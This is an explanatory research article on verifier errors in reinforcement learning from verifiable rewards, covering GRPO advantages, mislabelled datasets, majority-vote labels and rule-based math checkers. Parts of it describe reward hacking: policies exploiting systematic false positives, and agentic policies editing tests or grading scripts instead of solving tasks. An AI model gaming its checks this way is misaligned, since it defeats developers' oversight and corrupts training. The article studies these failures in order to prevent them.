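# Noisy verifiers in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards: how reference answers, unit tests and LLM judges go wrong

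## What a verifier does in training and the two ways it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the attempts marked right more likely. Nobody has to read the attempts or write a worked solution. Developers first used RLVR for mathematics and programming, and have since extended it to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where checking is harder.

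The model in training is the *policy*, and one attempt at a problem is a *rollout*. The *verifier* turns each rollout into a reward. It may compare the final answer with a stored reference answer, run a program against a test suite, or use a second language model to judge the rollout. The reward is usually 1 or 0, and it is the only feedback the policy gets on a rollout. Sometimes the verifier assigns the wrong reward.

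### Where the method came from, and why people trusted its rewards

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the term RLVR in *Tülu 3*. The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second network, the reward model, learns from people's preferences and then scores the policy's responses. Lambert and colleagues kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave 10 points for a correct response and 0 otherwise. They trained on roughly 30,000 prompts, about half of them school and competition mathematics and the rest instructions with constraints that a program can check. When they also tried adding the reward model's scores to the verified reward, the results got noisier.

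The method became famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). DeepSeek-AI trained one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without first having it imitate worked solutions. The model had to put its final mathematical answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a rule could check it. For competition programming, test cases checked the code. A second reward, for using the right tags around the reasoning, had equal weight. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run took 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, so the verifier scored more than five million answers.

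DeepSeek-AI chose rules over a learned reward model because its researchers had seen policies exploit learned reward models during large-scale training. This is called *reward hacking*, where a policy gains reward through a flaw in the verifier instead of doing the task. A rule looked safer because it doesn't reward confident prose. When the researchers later needed a preference-based reward for general helpfulness, they used it only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

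In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described verifiable rewards as "objective (non-gameable)" and gave that as the reason developers could train against them for so long. The textbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) is more careful, describing them as hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal". Passing the tests is a proxy for the program being right, and a wrong program can pass if the tests miss its errors.

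### How verdicts become training signal

DeepSeek-R1 and much of the work since use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO, the older standard, trains an additional network to predict the policy's expected reward, then compares each rollout's reward with that prediction. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same problem and uses their average reward in place of the prediction.

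For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage sets how hard training pushes on that rollout. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the core of the update as

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

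Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y_i$ to problem $x$. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Full implementations also limit how much one update can change the policy, and often penalize drift from an earlier copy of the model.

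If the verifier rewards one rollout in a group of eight, the mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. The rewarded rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ +2.65, and each of the other seven gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ −0.38. If the verifier rewards four of the eight, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each rewarded rollout gets +1 and each of the others gets −1.

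| Rewarded rollouts out of 8 | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

In the first and last rows every reward is the same, so there is nothing to compare and the group teaches the policy nothing. (The standard deviation is zero there; implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by it.)

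Suppose that all eight rollouts are wrong and the verifier rewards one of them by mistake. With correct verdicts, the group would fall in the first row and leave the policy unchanged. Instead, the formula gives the rewarded rollout an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would give a lone correct solution to a hard problem. That advantage applies to every token of the response, so the faulty step becomes more likely along with everything around it. The seven other rollouts become slightly less likely, including any that went wrong only in the last line.

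If the verifier also rewards one rollout that is in fact correct, the row for two rewarded rollouts applies. The correct solution then gets an advantage of +1.73 instead of +2.65, and the wrong one also gets +1.73.

A verifier can also reject a correct answer. If only one of the eight rollouts is correct and it gets a 0, the rewards are those in the first row, and the rare success contributes nothing to the update. If all eight are correct and the verifier rejects one, perhaps for unusual notation, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65. Advantages are largest in magnitude when one verdict differs from the rest of the group, and a mistaken verdict is often the one that differs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, states more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

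### Two error rates and one index

Write $r$ for the reward that the verifier gives and $r^*$ for the reward it ought to give. A *false positive* is a wrong response that the verifier rewards. A *false negative* is a correct response that it rejects. The corresponding rates are

$$\text{FPR} = P(r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \text{FNR} = P(r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$$

The false-positive rate is thus a share of the wrong responses, and the false-negative rate a share of the correct ones. The fraction of rewards that are deserved therefore also depends on how often the policy is correct. Suppose a verifier has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%, and the policy solves half of its problems. Out of 1,000 rollouts, the verifier rewards 450 correct ones and 25 wrong ones. If the problems are much harder and the policy solves only 5% of them, a verifier with the same error rates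 rewards 45 correct rollouts and about 48 wrong ones, so more than half of the rewards go to wrong responses.

A verifier's error rate depends on how the developer defines a correct response. Most studies require only that the final answer is right. Gupta and Joshi note that a developer who wants valid reasoning must also count a right answer reached through flawed steps as a false positive, which gives a verifier that checks only the answer a much higher error rate on the same rollouts.

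A common summary of the two rates is *Youden's J*, an index from statistics:

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

J also equals the rate at which the verifier rewards correct responses minus the rate at which it rewards wrong ones. For the verifier above, J = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that flips a coin or rewards everything has J = 0, because it rewards correct and wrong responses equally often. If J is negative, the verifier rewards wrong responses more often than correct ones.

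If the verifier's errors depend only on whether the response is correct, the average reward is $\text{FPR} + J \cdot r^*$. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant FPR and leaves an average gap of J between the rewards for correct and incorrect responses. Rad and colleagues derive from this that the sign of J decides whether training improves or degrades the policy. But J depends only on the sum of the two error rates, so it doesn't show which kind of error the verifier makes. A verifier whose only error is accepting 30% of incorrect responses and one whose only error is rejecting 30% of correct responses both have a J of 0.7.

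### Random and systematic error

The "if" condition in the last derivation is a strong assumption. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error by whether that assumption holds. The probability of a *random error* depends only on whether the response is correct. A *systematic error* also depends on some other property of the problem or the response, so it recurs whenever that property does.

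Purely random error mostly comes from experimenters who add it deliberately. Egashira and colleagues took an exact verifier for arithmetic problems and flipped its verdict on correct or on wrong responses with a fixed probability, 20% or 50%. Gupta and Joshi report a systematic error from an audit of mathematics checkers, in which a sequence of checks accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. If the reference is 12,000, a response of 12,001 always gets the reward.

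Random and systematic errors can show the same rate in a test before training. For example, a verifier might accept 5% of wrong responses. If its errors are random, every wrong response has the same 5% chance of being accepted, so no kind of wrong response is rewarded more than another. If they are systematic, the verifier might always accept the 5% that share a certain feature and reject the rest. Wrong responses with that feature then get the same reward as correct ones. The policy can drift towards that feature, or away from one that triggers false negatives, and the measured error rates change as it does. Egashira and colleagues point out that the rates stay constant throughout training if errors are random. A rate measured on the starting model therefore describes the whole run only if the errors are random, and those of real checkers mostly are not. A systematic false positive is *exploitable*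 if the policy produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and these are the errors that lead to reward hacking.

The problem predates language models. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that observe one reward while the designer intends another. In its formal model, a corruption function links the two rewards and can vary between states of the world. One example is a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It scored about 20% more than a winning strategy would have, but lost every race. The paper distinguishes this kind of error, which made the boat's score too high on every lap, from the ordinary noise that most reinforcement learning methods already allowed for, which averages out over many observations.

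They also proved that an agent can do little about this using only the rewards it observes. Suppose that any corruption is possible. Then every world has a mirror image in which good and bad are swapped, but a different corruption function makes the observed rewards identical. An agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it must behave the same way in both, and whatever true reward it gains in one it loses in the other. In the worst case, therefore, any agent falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst agent would.

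The theorem is deliberately extreme, since real verifiers are far from arbitrary. But a version of it still applies to them, in that one cannot tell from a verifier's verdicts alone which ones are wrong. Everitt and colleagues got positive results once the agent had other evidence about a state, such as a careful human evaluation under conditions known to be safe. In work on RLVR, the counterpart to this evidence is an *oracle*, a trusted check that usually takes too many resources to run on every rollout.

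### Where the errors enter

For example, a model in training might have to find the probability that two fair dice give an even sum. The reference answer is 1/2.

First, the task or its reference can be wrong. If the stored answer were 1/3, the verifier would reject every correct rollout for this problem and reward any that answered 1/3. The verifier checks all eight rollouts against the same reference, so the error affects the whole group. A reference can also be incomplete, as when an equation has two valid solutions and the key lists one. Tasks checked by formal proof can have the same problem. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. As Gupta and Joshi observe, it does not check whether that statement says what the problem's author meant.

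Next, the verifier must find the answer in the response. For school mathematics, Lambert and colleagues extracted the last number the model produced. Under that rule, a correct rollout that ends "the probability is 1/2, the same as for a single die to land on 2, 4 or 6" would be marked wrong because the verifier would extract 6. Requiring the answer in a box avoids this error, but a correct rollout without the box may then get no reward. Mistakes at this step mostly produce false negatives, since a garbled extraction rarely matches the reference.

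If the verifier then compares strings, it will reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". If it runs tests on a program, a wrong program passes when no test covers the inputs on which it fails. When neither a rule nor a test can check the response, a language model judges it, and both the content and the phrasing of the response can affect the verdict.

Gupta and Joshi describe another way to exploit a verifier, which is not possible in the dice problem. A policy that works as an agent, running commands and editing files, may be able to access the tests or the grading script and change them instead of satisfying them.

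## Collecting reference answers: errors in human and synthetic labels

An answer checker can be no better than its reference answer. When that answer is wrong and the policy sometimes produces it, GRPO reinforces the mistake. A policy that never produces it learns nothing from the problem.

### How a reference comes to be wrong

Some reference answers are wrong because of simple mistakes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine public benchmarks in which a model applies written rules to a case. In one, RuleArena Tax, a program computes the reference answers from a tax form. Line 22 of the form should be one line minus another, or zero if the result is negative, but the program keeps the negative number. For one taxpayer it carries −1,090 forward, so the stored answer is a refund of $387 when the correct answer is $703 of tax owed. Restoring the missing step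 changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

Running such a program again won't reveal the error, because the program will repeat it. A correct total is also weak evidence that the program is right. In a tax case from another benchmark, DeonticBench, the reference program counts the taxpayer's dependent father twice and leaves out the taxpayer's own exemption. The two mistakes cancel, so the exemptions still come to the correct $4,000.

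Other reference answers are correct given what the annotator saw, but the model sees less. LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, includes tax questions with a short extract from the statute. In one case that Xiao and Cai examined, the full statute supports the reference answer, but the extract lacks the table of tax rates. PolicyGuardBench asks whether a summary of an agent's actions breaks a policy, and its releases contain 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels, so no model can match every label. Xiao and Cai could not tell whether the summaries had lost the detail that separated the cases or some labels were wrong.

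An annotator can also misread the question. One question in ConditionalQA, a dataset with answers drawn from policy documents, asks who may accompany a worker to a grievance meeting *other than* a colleague or a union representative. The reference answer lists both.

A mathematics key may omit a valid solution, and even a single answer can take forms that its author did not foresee. One problem asks whether there is a fraction equal to 7/13 whose denominator exceeds its numerator by 24. The stored answer is 28/52, so a response of "yes" fails, although it answers the question. (Checkers that reject an equivalent form of the same answer cause similar losses, but there the fault is in the comparison.)

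### How often human labels are wrong

The best-measured case is text-to-SQL, where a model turns an English question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. An annotator writes a reference query for each question. The verifier runs the model's query and the reference query, and rewards the model if the results match. BIRD and Spider are the two most used datasets.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, drew 600 items at random from BIRD's training set. One author proposed a correction for each faulty item and a second checked it, and they repeated this until the correction passed. They corrected 372 items (62%).

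In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) found errors in 68 of 200 random items (34%) from BIRD's development set. They then built an automatic auditor and ran it on the full development sets of both datasets. They also collected the results of earlier audits, which the table lists by project name.

| Items audited | Auditor | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD, 600 training items | Zhu and Kang, by hand | 62% |
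| BIRD, 200 development items | Zhou and colleagues, by hand | 34% |
| BIRD, development set | SALUS, automatic estimate | 37% |
| BIRD, development set | SQLDriller, by hand | 50.1% |
| BIRD, development set | NL2SQL-BUGs | 6.9% |
| BIRD, smaller development set | SAPAR, with human review | 52.8% |
| Spider, development set | SALUS, automatic estimate | 27% |
| Spider, test set | SQLDriller, by hand | 37.7% |

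Zhou and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in method and in what counts as an error. The reference query for an ambiguous question, for example, may reflect only one of several fair readings. But all but one of these figures are above a quarter, so it would be unwise to assume that a similar dataset is much cleaner without checking a sample.

In November 2025, BIRD's maintainers released a revised development set after an expert review by five PhD students and industry engineers, but 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found remained. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reviewers, like the people who wrote the labels, get tired and struggle with difficult domains.

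SALUS instead has language models from different providers each write a query for the same question. If their results all match each other but not the reference, the reference is suspect. Suppose that each model is right 65% of the time and that they err independently. The chance that four models are all wrong and still agree is at most $0.35^4$, or 1.5%. Real models make some of the same mistakes, so this figure is optimistic. SALUS therefore adds other signals, such as whether the query for a "how many" question counts something, and learns which model to trust on which sort of query. On 298 items with hand-checked labels, it scored 0.92 on F1, a measure that combines the share of flagged items that are wrong with the share of wrong items that are flagged. A simple vote among four models scored 0.89, so most of the benefit comes from having several independent attempts at the question.

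Fewer error rates have been measured outside SQL. Gupta and Joshi cite wrong reference solutions for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which mark individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong.

Human preference labels, which record an annotator's choice between two responses or rating of one, have the same problem. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched two public collections for records that contradict similar ones. HelpSteer2 rates responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Among the 8,433 responses with top marks, Song and colleagues looked for ones that made a model worse at predicting other top-rated responses, and paired them with similar responses that had low marks. A language model then judged whether both responses in a pair had the same flaw,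 and found that they did in 18 of 70 pairs, against 4 of 70 in a control group. The flaws in the top-rated responses included invented citations and wrong dates, which suggests that annotators reward fluent writing without checking it.

The control group's pairs also came from records with conflicting marks, so its 6% isn't an error rate for the whole dataset. The errors do matter for training, though. Song and colleagues repaired or removed the suspect records in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of 160,800 preference pairs, and retrained a model from scratch. The model's agreement with the test labels rose by only 0.5 to 0.6 points overall, but by 3.1 to 3.5 points on test pairs whose labels had needed repair.

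### Using the policy's majority answer as the reference

Developers can replace human answers with the policy's own most common answer. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test problems without their reference answers. For each problem, the policy generated 64 responses, and the most common final answer became the label. They then used GRPO to train the policy on 32 of those responses, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it did nearly as well as when trained on the true answers.

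Early in training on AIME 2024, the majority-vote answer was correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call the reason a "lucky hit". When the label is wrong, every wrong response that differs from it still gets the correct reward of 0.

Suppose the true answer is 5 and eight rollouts give 3, 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12. The vote picks 3, so the two rollouts with 3 are wrongly rewarded and the one with 5 wrongly gets 0, but the other five verdicts are right. The share of correct verdicts rises as the wrong answers become more scattered. If the winner has 8 votes out of 64 and the true answer has 1, then 55 of the 64 verdicts (86%) are right. The answers in the experiment were scattered, and the starting model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its responses.

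The 92% figure doesn't measure the quality of the training signal. In the group of eight, the two rollouts that wrongly answered 3 get an advantage of +1.73, and the correct one gets −0.58. The false-positive rate on this problem is 2/7 and the false-negative rate is 1, so J is −2/7. Any problem with a wrong majority label has a negative J, however many verdicts are right, because the only rewarded answer is wrong. The useful signal comes from the problems where the vote is right. Zuo and colleagues add that the labels can improve during training, since a better policy produces better votes.

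Majority labels can also get worse during training. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority labels. At first it matched or beat the same model trained with true labels. Later the majority reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test scores fell. The team tuned four training settings across five self-reward methods, and nearly all the runs eventually degraded. With the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

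Their explanation is that voting sharpens what the policy already prefers. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current policy. If training ran to its optimum with the label held fixed, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 30% would go to 54%, then 76%, then 90%. Real training takes only one step towards the optimum in each round, so it moves in the same direction more slowly. He and colleagues prove that if the majority never changes and its share keeps growing, the policy ends up always giving the initial majority answer, whether or not it is correct.

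They also trained on 25 individual problems, using the policy's confidence as the reward instead of a vote. The policy's answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the policy became more confident in its initial answer.

Wrong labels seem to cause the collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared training on majority labels with training on the same labels after masking the wrong ones, and the masked run stayed stable. In the unmasked run, label accuracy fell steadily before test scores dropped, as each wrong vote made the next one more likely.

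Collapse also depends on the number of problems. He and colleagues saw no collapse in 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but always saw it with 512 or more. Even when they picked 32 problems on which nearly every majority label was wrong, the model improved on AIME 2024 and on the AMC, an easier competition. They suspect that a small set changes the policy only locally. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers a more specific explanation, that updates on different problems share a direction and so add up as problems accumulate. In its experiments, removing that shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it caused collapse again. This helps explain Zuo and colleagues' good results, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Majority labels look reasonable for adapting a model to a small set of problems, but risky as a replacement for an answer key in a long training run.

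### What wrong references cost

In 2025, wrong reference answers seemed to do little harm when the policy being trained didn't write them. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of useless reward. True labels raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, and the first version of the paper reported a gain of 24.1 points from labels that were all supposed to be incorrect.

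Shao and colleagues had made those labels by collecting answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked a random sample of 20 and found that 8 were correct. In each case, either the problem had several valid answers and the key listed only one, or the checker had failed to recognize the same answer in another form.

They then cleaned the set in four steps:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, given the problem and its original key.
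2. A symbolic checker compared the "incorrect" label with that list.
3. GPT-5 judged the labels that the symbolic checker had not matched, to catch differences of format.
4. The researchers read 100 of the judge's decisions, added any mistakes they found to its instructions, and ran it again on a new sample.

The last sample of 100 had no errors, which puts the judge's true error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. GPT-5 Pro could list a wrong answer as valid, but that was harmless here because at worst it discarded a label that really was wrong. The procedure removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems with incorrect labels.

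Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on this set and on clean labels, with the same settings. The model trained on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in score grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

The wrong labels were easy to learn because they were the model's own earlier answers. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with clean labels, and its responses grew shorter. The trained model beat the untrained one when each had one attempt per problem, but did up to 6.1% worse when each had several. So the training made the model more consistent but narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

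Labels with no connection to the problem did more damage. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as labels, the trained model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than the untrained one. This may be because most groups in GRPO then contain no match and produce no update, so the few updates that do occur come from accidental matches. In a group of 16, a single accidental match gets an advantage of +3.87.

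Other studies found more tolerance of wrong labels. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) replaced 60% of its labels with random wrong ones and still got good results. With 90% replaced, the model did worse than one trained on a single correctly labelled problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used a harsher test, replacing true answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Meta's Llama model degraded once half the labels were wrong, as did Qwen on graph problems.

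These results conflict less than their titles suggest. A model can improve on its starting point and still fall well short of what it would have achieved with clean labels. The studies that report tolerance to label noise emphasize the improvement, while Zhu and Kang measured the shortfall, which is the more useful comparison for someone deciding whether to pay for better labels. The tolerance also depends on having enough correct labels left to learn from.

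Real labeling mistakes also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on their 600 BIRD items, once with the original reference queries and once with the corrected ones. They tested the models on a development set in which an outside company had corrected 161 of 498 items. Models trained on the original queries were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate. A method that adjusts the gradient for known error rates did not reliably close the gap. BIRD is a severe case, with 62% of the sample wrong, so the result is weak evidence about datasets with a few percent of bad labels. In the mathematics runs, 10% bad labels lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points.

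### Why useless rewards seemed to work

Correct labels among the "incorrect" ones can't explain all the results in *Spurious Rewards*. When Shao and colleagues assigned each reward by coin flip, MATH-500 accuracy still rose by 21.4 points. A coin flip has a J of 0, so the improvement must come from something other than the reward, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the policy. With the usual setting, an update can raise a token's probability by at most 20% of its current value, so a token at 50% can gain 10 percentage points, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the cap leaves more room for tokens that are already common, which strengthens the policy's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math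 often reasons by writing code that it never runs, and the share of its responses that did so rose from 65% to over 90%. On this account, that habit happens to be correlated with correct answers. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, often gained nothing from random rewards.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this by turning clipping off. Accuracy under random rewards often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, the reverse of what Shao and colleagues would predict. Clipping applied to at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and they calculated that its effect on the update was at least 17 times smaller than the ordinary term's. Clipping made the policy more predictable, but that alone did not make it more accurate.

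*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, arguing that Qwen2.5 saw MATH-500 and similar benchmarks in its training data. On this view, random rewards don't teach the model any mathematics, but make it more likely to recall what it has memorized. The paper proposes freshly generated arithmetic problems as an uncontaminated alternative. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines Qwen2.5's internals to study why the model did not recall the answers before this training, and describes training on spurious rewards as a switch from general reasoning to memorized shortcuts.

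Chen and colleagues prefer a third account, based on the strength of the model. If $n_c$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are correct, they show that coin-flip rewards cost the correct rollouts, on average,

$$\frac{n_c\,(G - n_c)}{G}$$

in total reward above the group mean. For a group of 16 this is 4 when half of the rollouts are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong model loses less. The trouble is that the same expression gives the whole advantage that correct verdicts would have provided. Random rewards therefore leave the correct rollouts with no advantage on average, whatever the strength of the model. This can explain why strong models train more smoothly on noise, but not why they improve.

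Their experiments are more persuasive than the formula. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before the run broke down. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have been exposed to the same test problems, did not improve in the same way, so leaked problems are not enough to produce the effect. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the models the Llama model was derived from had also been exposed to MATH-500, so leakage may still be necessary. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle where it almost never wrote code, so the coding habit cannot be a general explanation.

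Part of the reported improvement from training may come from the model learning to put its answer where the checker can extract it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results for the same models. Most of the papers had reported starting scores that were much too low, often, it seems, because of poor prompts or answer extraction. In several cases the trained model did worse than the original model under a proper test.

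Format and leakage probably account for much of the effect on Qwen2.5-Math, though neither has been shown to account for all of it. A gain on MATH-500 from one family of models is poor evidence that labels don't matter. Zhu and Kang's tests included AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, both released after their model, and training on clean labels still gave better results.

### Choices for someone collecting labels

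A second annotator is most useful as a safeguard when given something specific to check. Zhu and Kang's second reader checked a proposed correction against the question and the database, and only two disagreements needed a third person. The general review of BIRD left most of the errors in place. Since careful checking is slow, it makes sense to start with the items where several strong models agree with each other but disagree with the reference answer. Song and colleagues used a similar filter on preference data. It flagged only 1% to 5% of records, and those contained confirmed errors 2.2 to 4.5 times as often as randomly chosen ones.

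When a problem has several valid answers, the answer key should include all of them. A strong model can propose the list, as GPT-5 Pro did when Zhu and Kang were looking for wrong labels. An invalid entry on their list affected at most one problem, but in a key used to assign rewards, the same entry causes a false positive every time the policy produces that answer. Someone should therefore check proposed answers before adding them to the key. It is often easier to rewrite the question so that it has only one answer, for example by asking for the *largest* solution.

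Re-verification should start with a small sample. Zhu and Kang's sample of twenty items was enough to reveal a serious problem, although its 40% error rate was well above the final 16.4%. The check has to cover the whole item as the policy will see it, including any table or rule that the answer depends on.

Some items are best dropped, such as the identical inputs with opposite labels in PolicyGuardBench, because neither label can be justified until someone restores the missing detail. But the items that models and annotators dispute are often the hard ones, so removing them all leaves an easier dataset. Song and colleagues exempt rare prompts from deletion for a related reason.

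When labels come from a majority vote, the size of the vote helps to decide which ones to keep. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 responses per problem and found that very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong. Those in between could be either, so they are the first to drop, or to send to an expert if the budget allows a few true labels. A vote can't catch a popular wrong answer, which gains votes with every round of training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore checks responses with an external tool before their votes decide the label.

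## Comparing an answer with the reference: rule-based checkers

Even when the reference answer is correct, a checker can fail to recognize the same answer written in another form. In mathematics, the checker is usually a program of hand-written rules. It extracts the final answer from the response, normalizes it (rewrites it in a standard form) and compares it with the reference. Math-Verify, a library from the AI company Hugging Face, is one of the most widely used checkers of this kind.

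### How a checker reaches a verdict

If the policy has to box its final answer, the checker takes the contents of the last box. Long reasoning makes extraction harder, because a response may propose several answers and withdraw some of them. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that changing only the extraction method can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

Normalization then removes differences that don't affect the value, such as extra spaces or a different LaTeX command for the same fraction. With too few rules, the checker rejects correct answers, but extra rules can make it accept wrong ones. In much of Europe, for example, "3,14" means 3.14. A rule that turns commas into decimal points handles this, but it also turns a list of the two numbers 3 and 14, written "3,14", into 3.14.

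The simplest checkers compare strings, so they reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". A numeric comparison converts both to decimals and accepts the answer. It needs a tolerance because a fraction such as 1/3 has no exact decimal form. A symbolic comparison uses an algebra program such as SymPy to test whether two expressions are equal, but the program may fail to parse an expression or run out of time. Some checkers try all three comparisons and accept the answer if any of them finds a match. This recognizes more correct answers, but it also lets through every wrong answer that any one of them accepts.

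The table lists equivalent answers that rule-based checkers can miss, taken from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Reference | Response | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| (1 − p²)/3 | (−p² + 1)/3 | Algebra |
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | A rule linking intervals and inequalities |
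| The number of ways to choose 4 of n | n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 | The formula behind the notation |
| π/4 | 45° | Conversion between units of angle |
| NaCl | sodium chloride | Chemistry |
| A stopped clock shows the correct time more often. | stopped | The question |

A developer can add a rule for most of these rows, but the last one requires reading the question, which most rule-based checkers ignore.

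### An audit with known answers

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in 43 ways to find out which forms cause the most checker errors. Many of the rewrites, such as adding a full stop, preserve the answer's value by construction, so any rejection is an error and nobody has to judge it. Other rewrites change the value, for example by adding 1, so any acceptance is an error. Xin ran the rewrites through four checker configurations and collected 307,420 verdicts.

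| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Inputs with a verdict | Accepted when there was a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Sequence of string, numeric and symbolic checks | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (the default) | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions only | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

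The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs. A benchmark score can therefore depend heavily on a setting that papers rarely report.

The ranking depends on which answers are counted. Xin scored each configuration only on the forms it is supposed to handle. The string normalizer's 95.2% therefore leaves out unreduced fractions (such as 2/4 for 1/2) and rewritten sets, all of which it rejected. About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic. Without them, the range of scores narrows to 57.5–88.3%, and the sequence of checks moves slightly ahead of the string normalizer.

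Hugging Face earlier reported that a standard evaluation program accepts only about 94% of its own reference answers, and blamed LaTeX parsing. In Xin's audit, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of failures in default Math-Verify and 74.1% in the plain-expression version. Both versions accepted the LaTeX for 1/2 but rejected it when it ended with a full stop or a line break.

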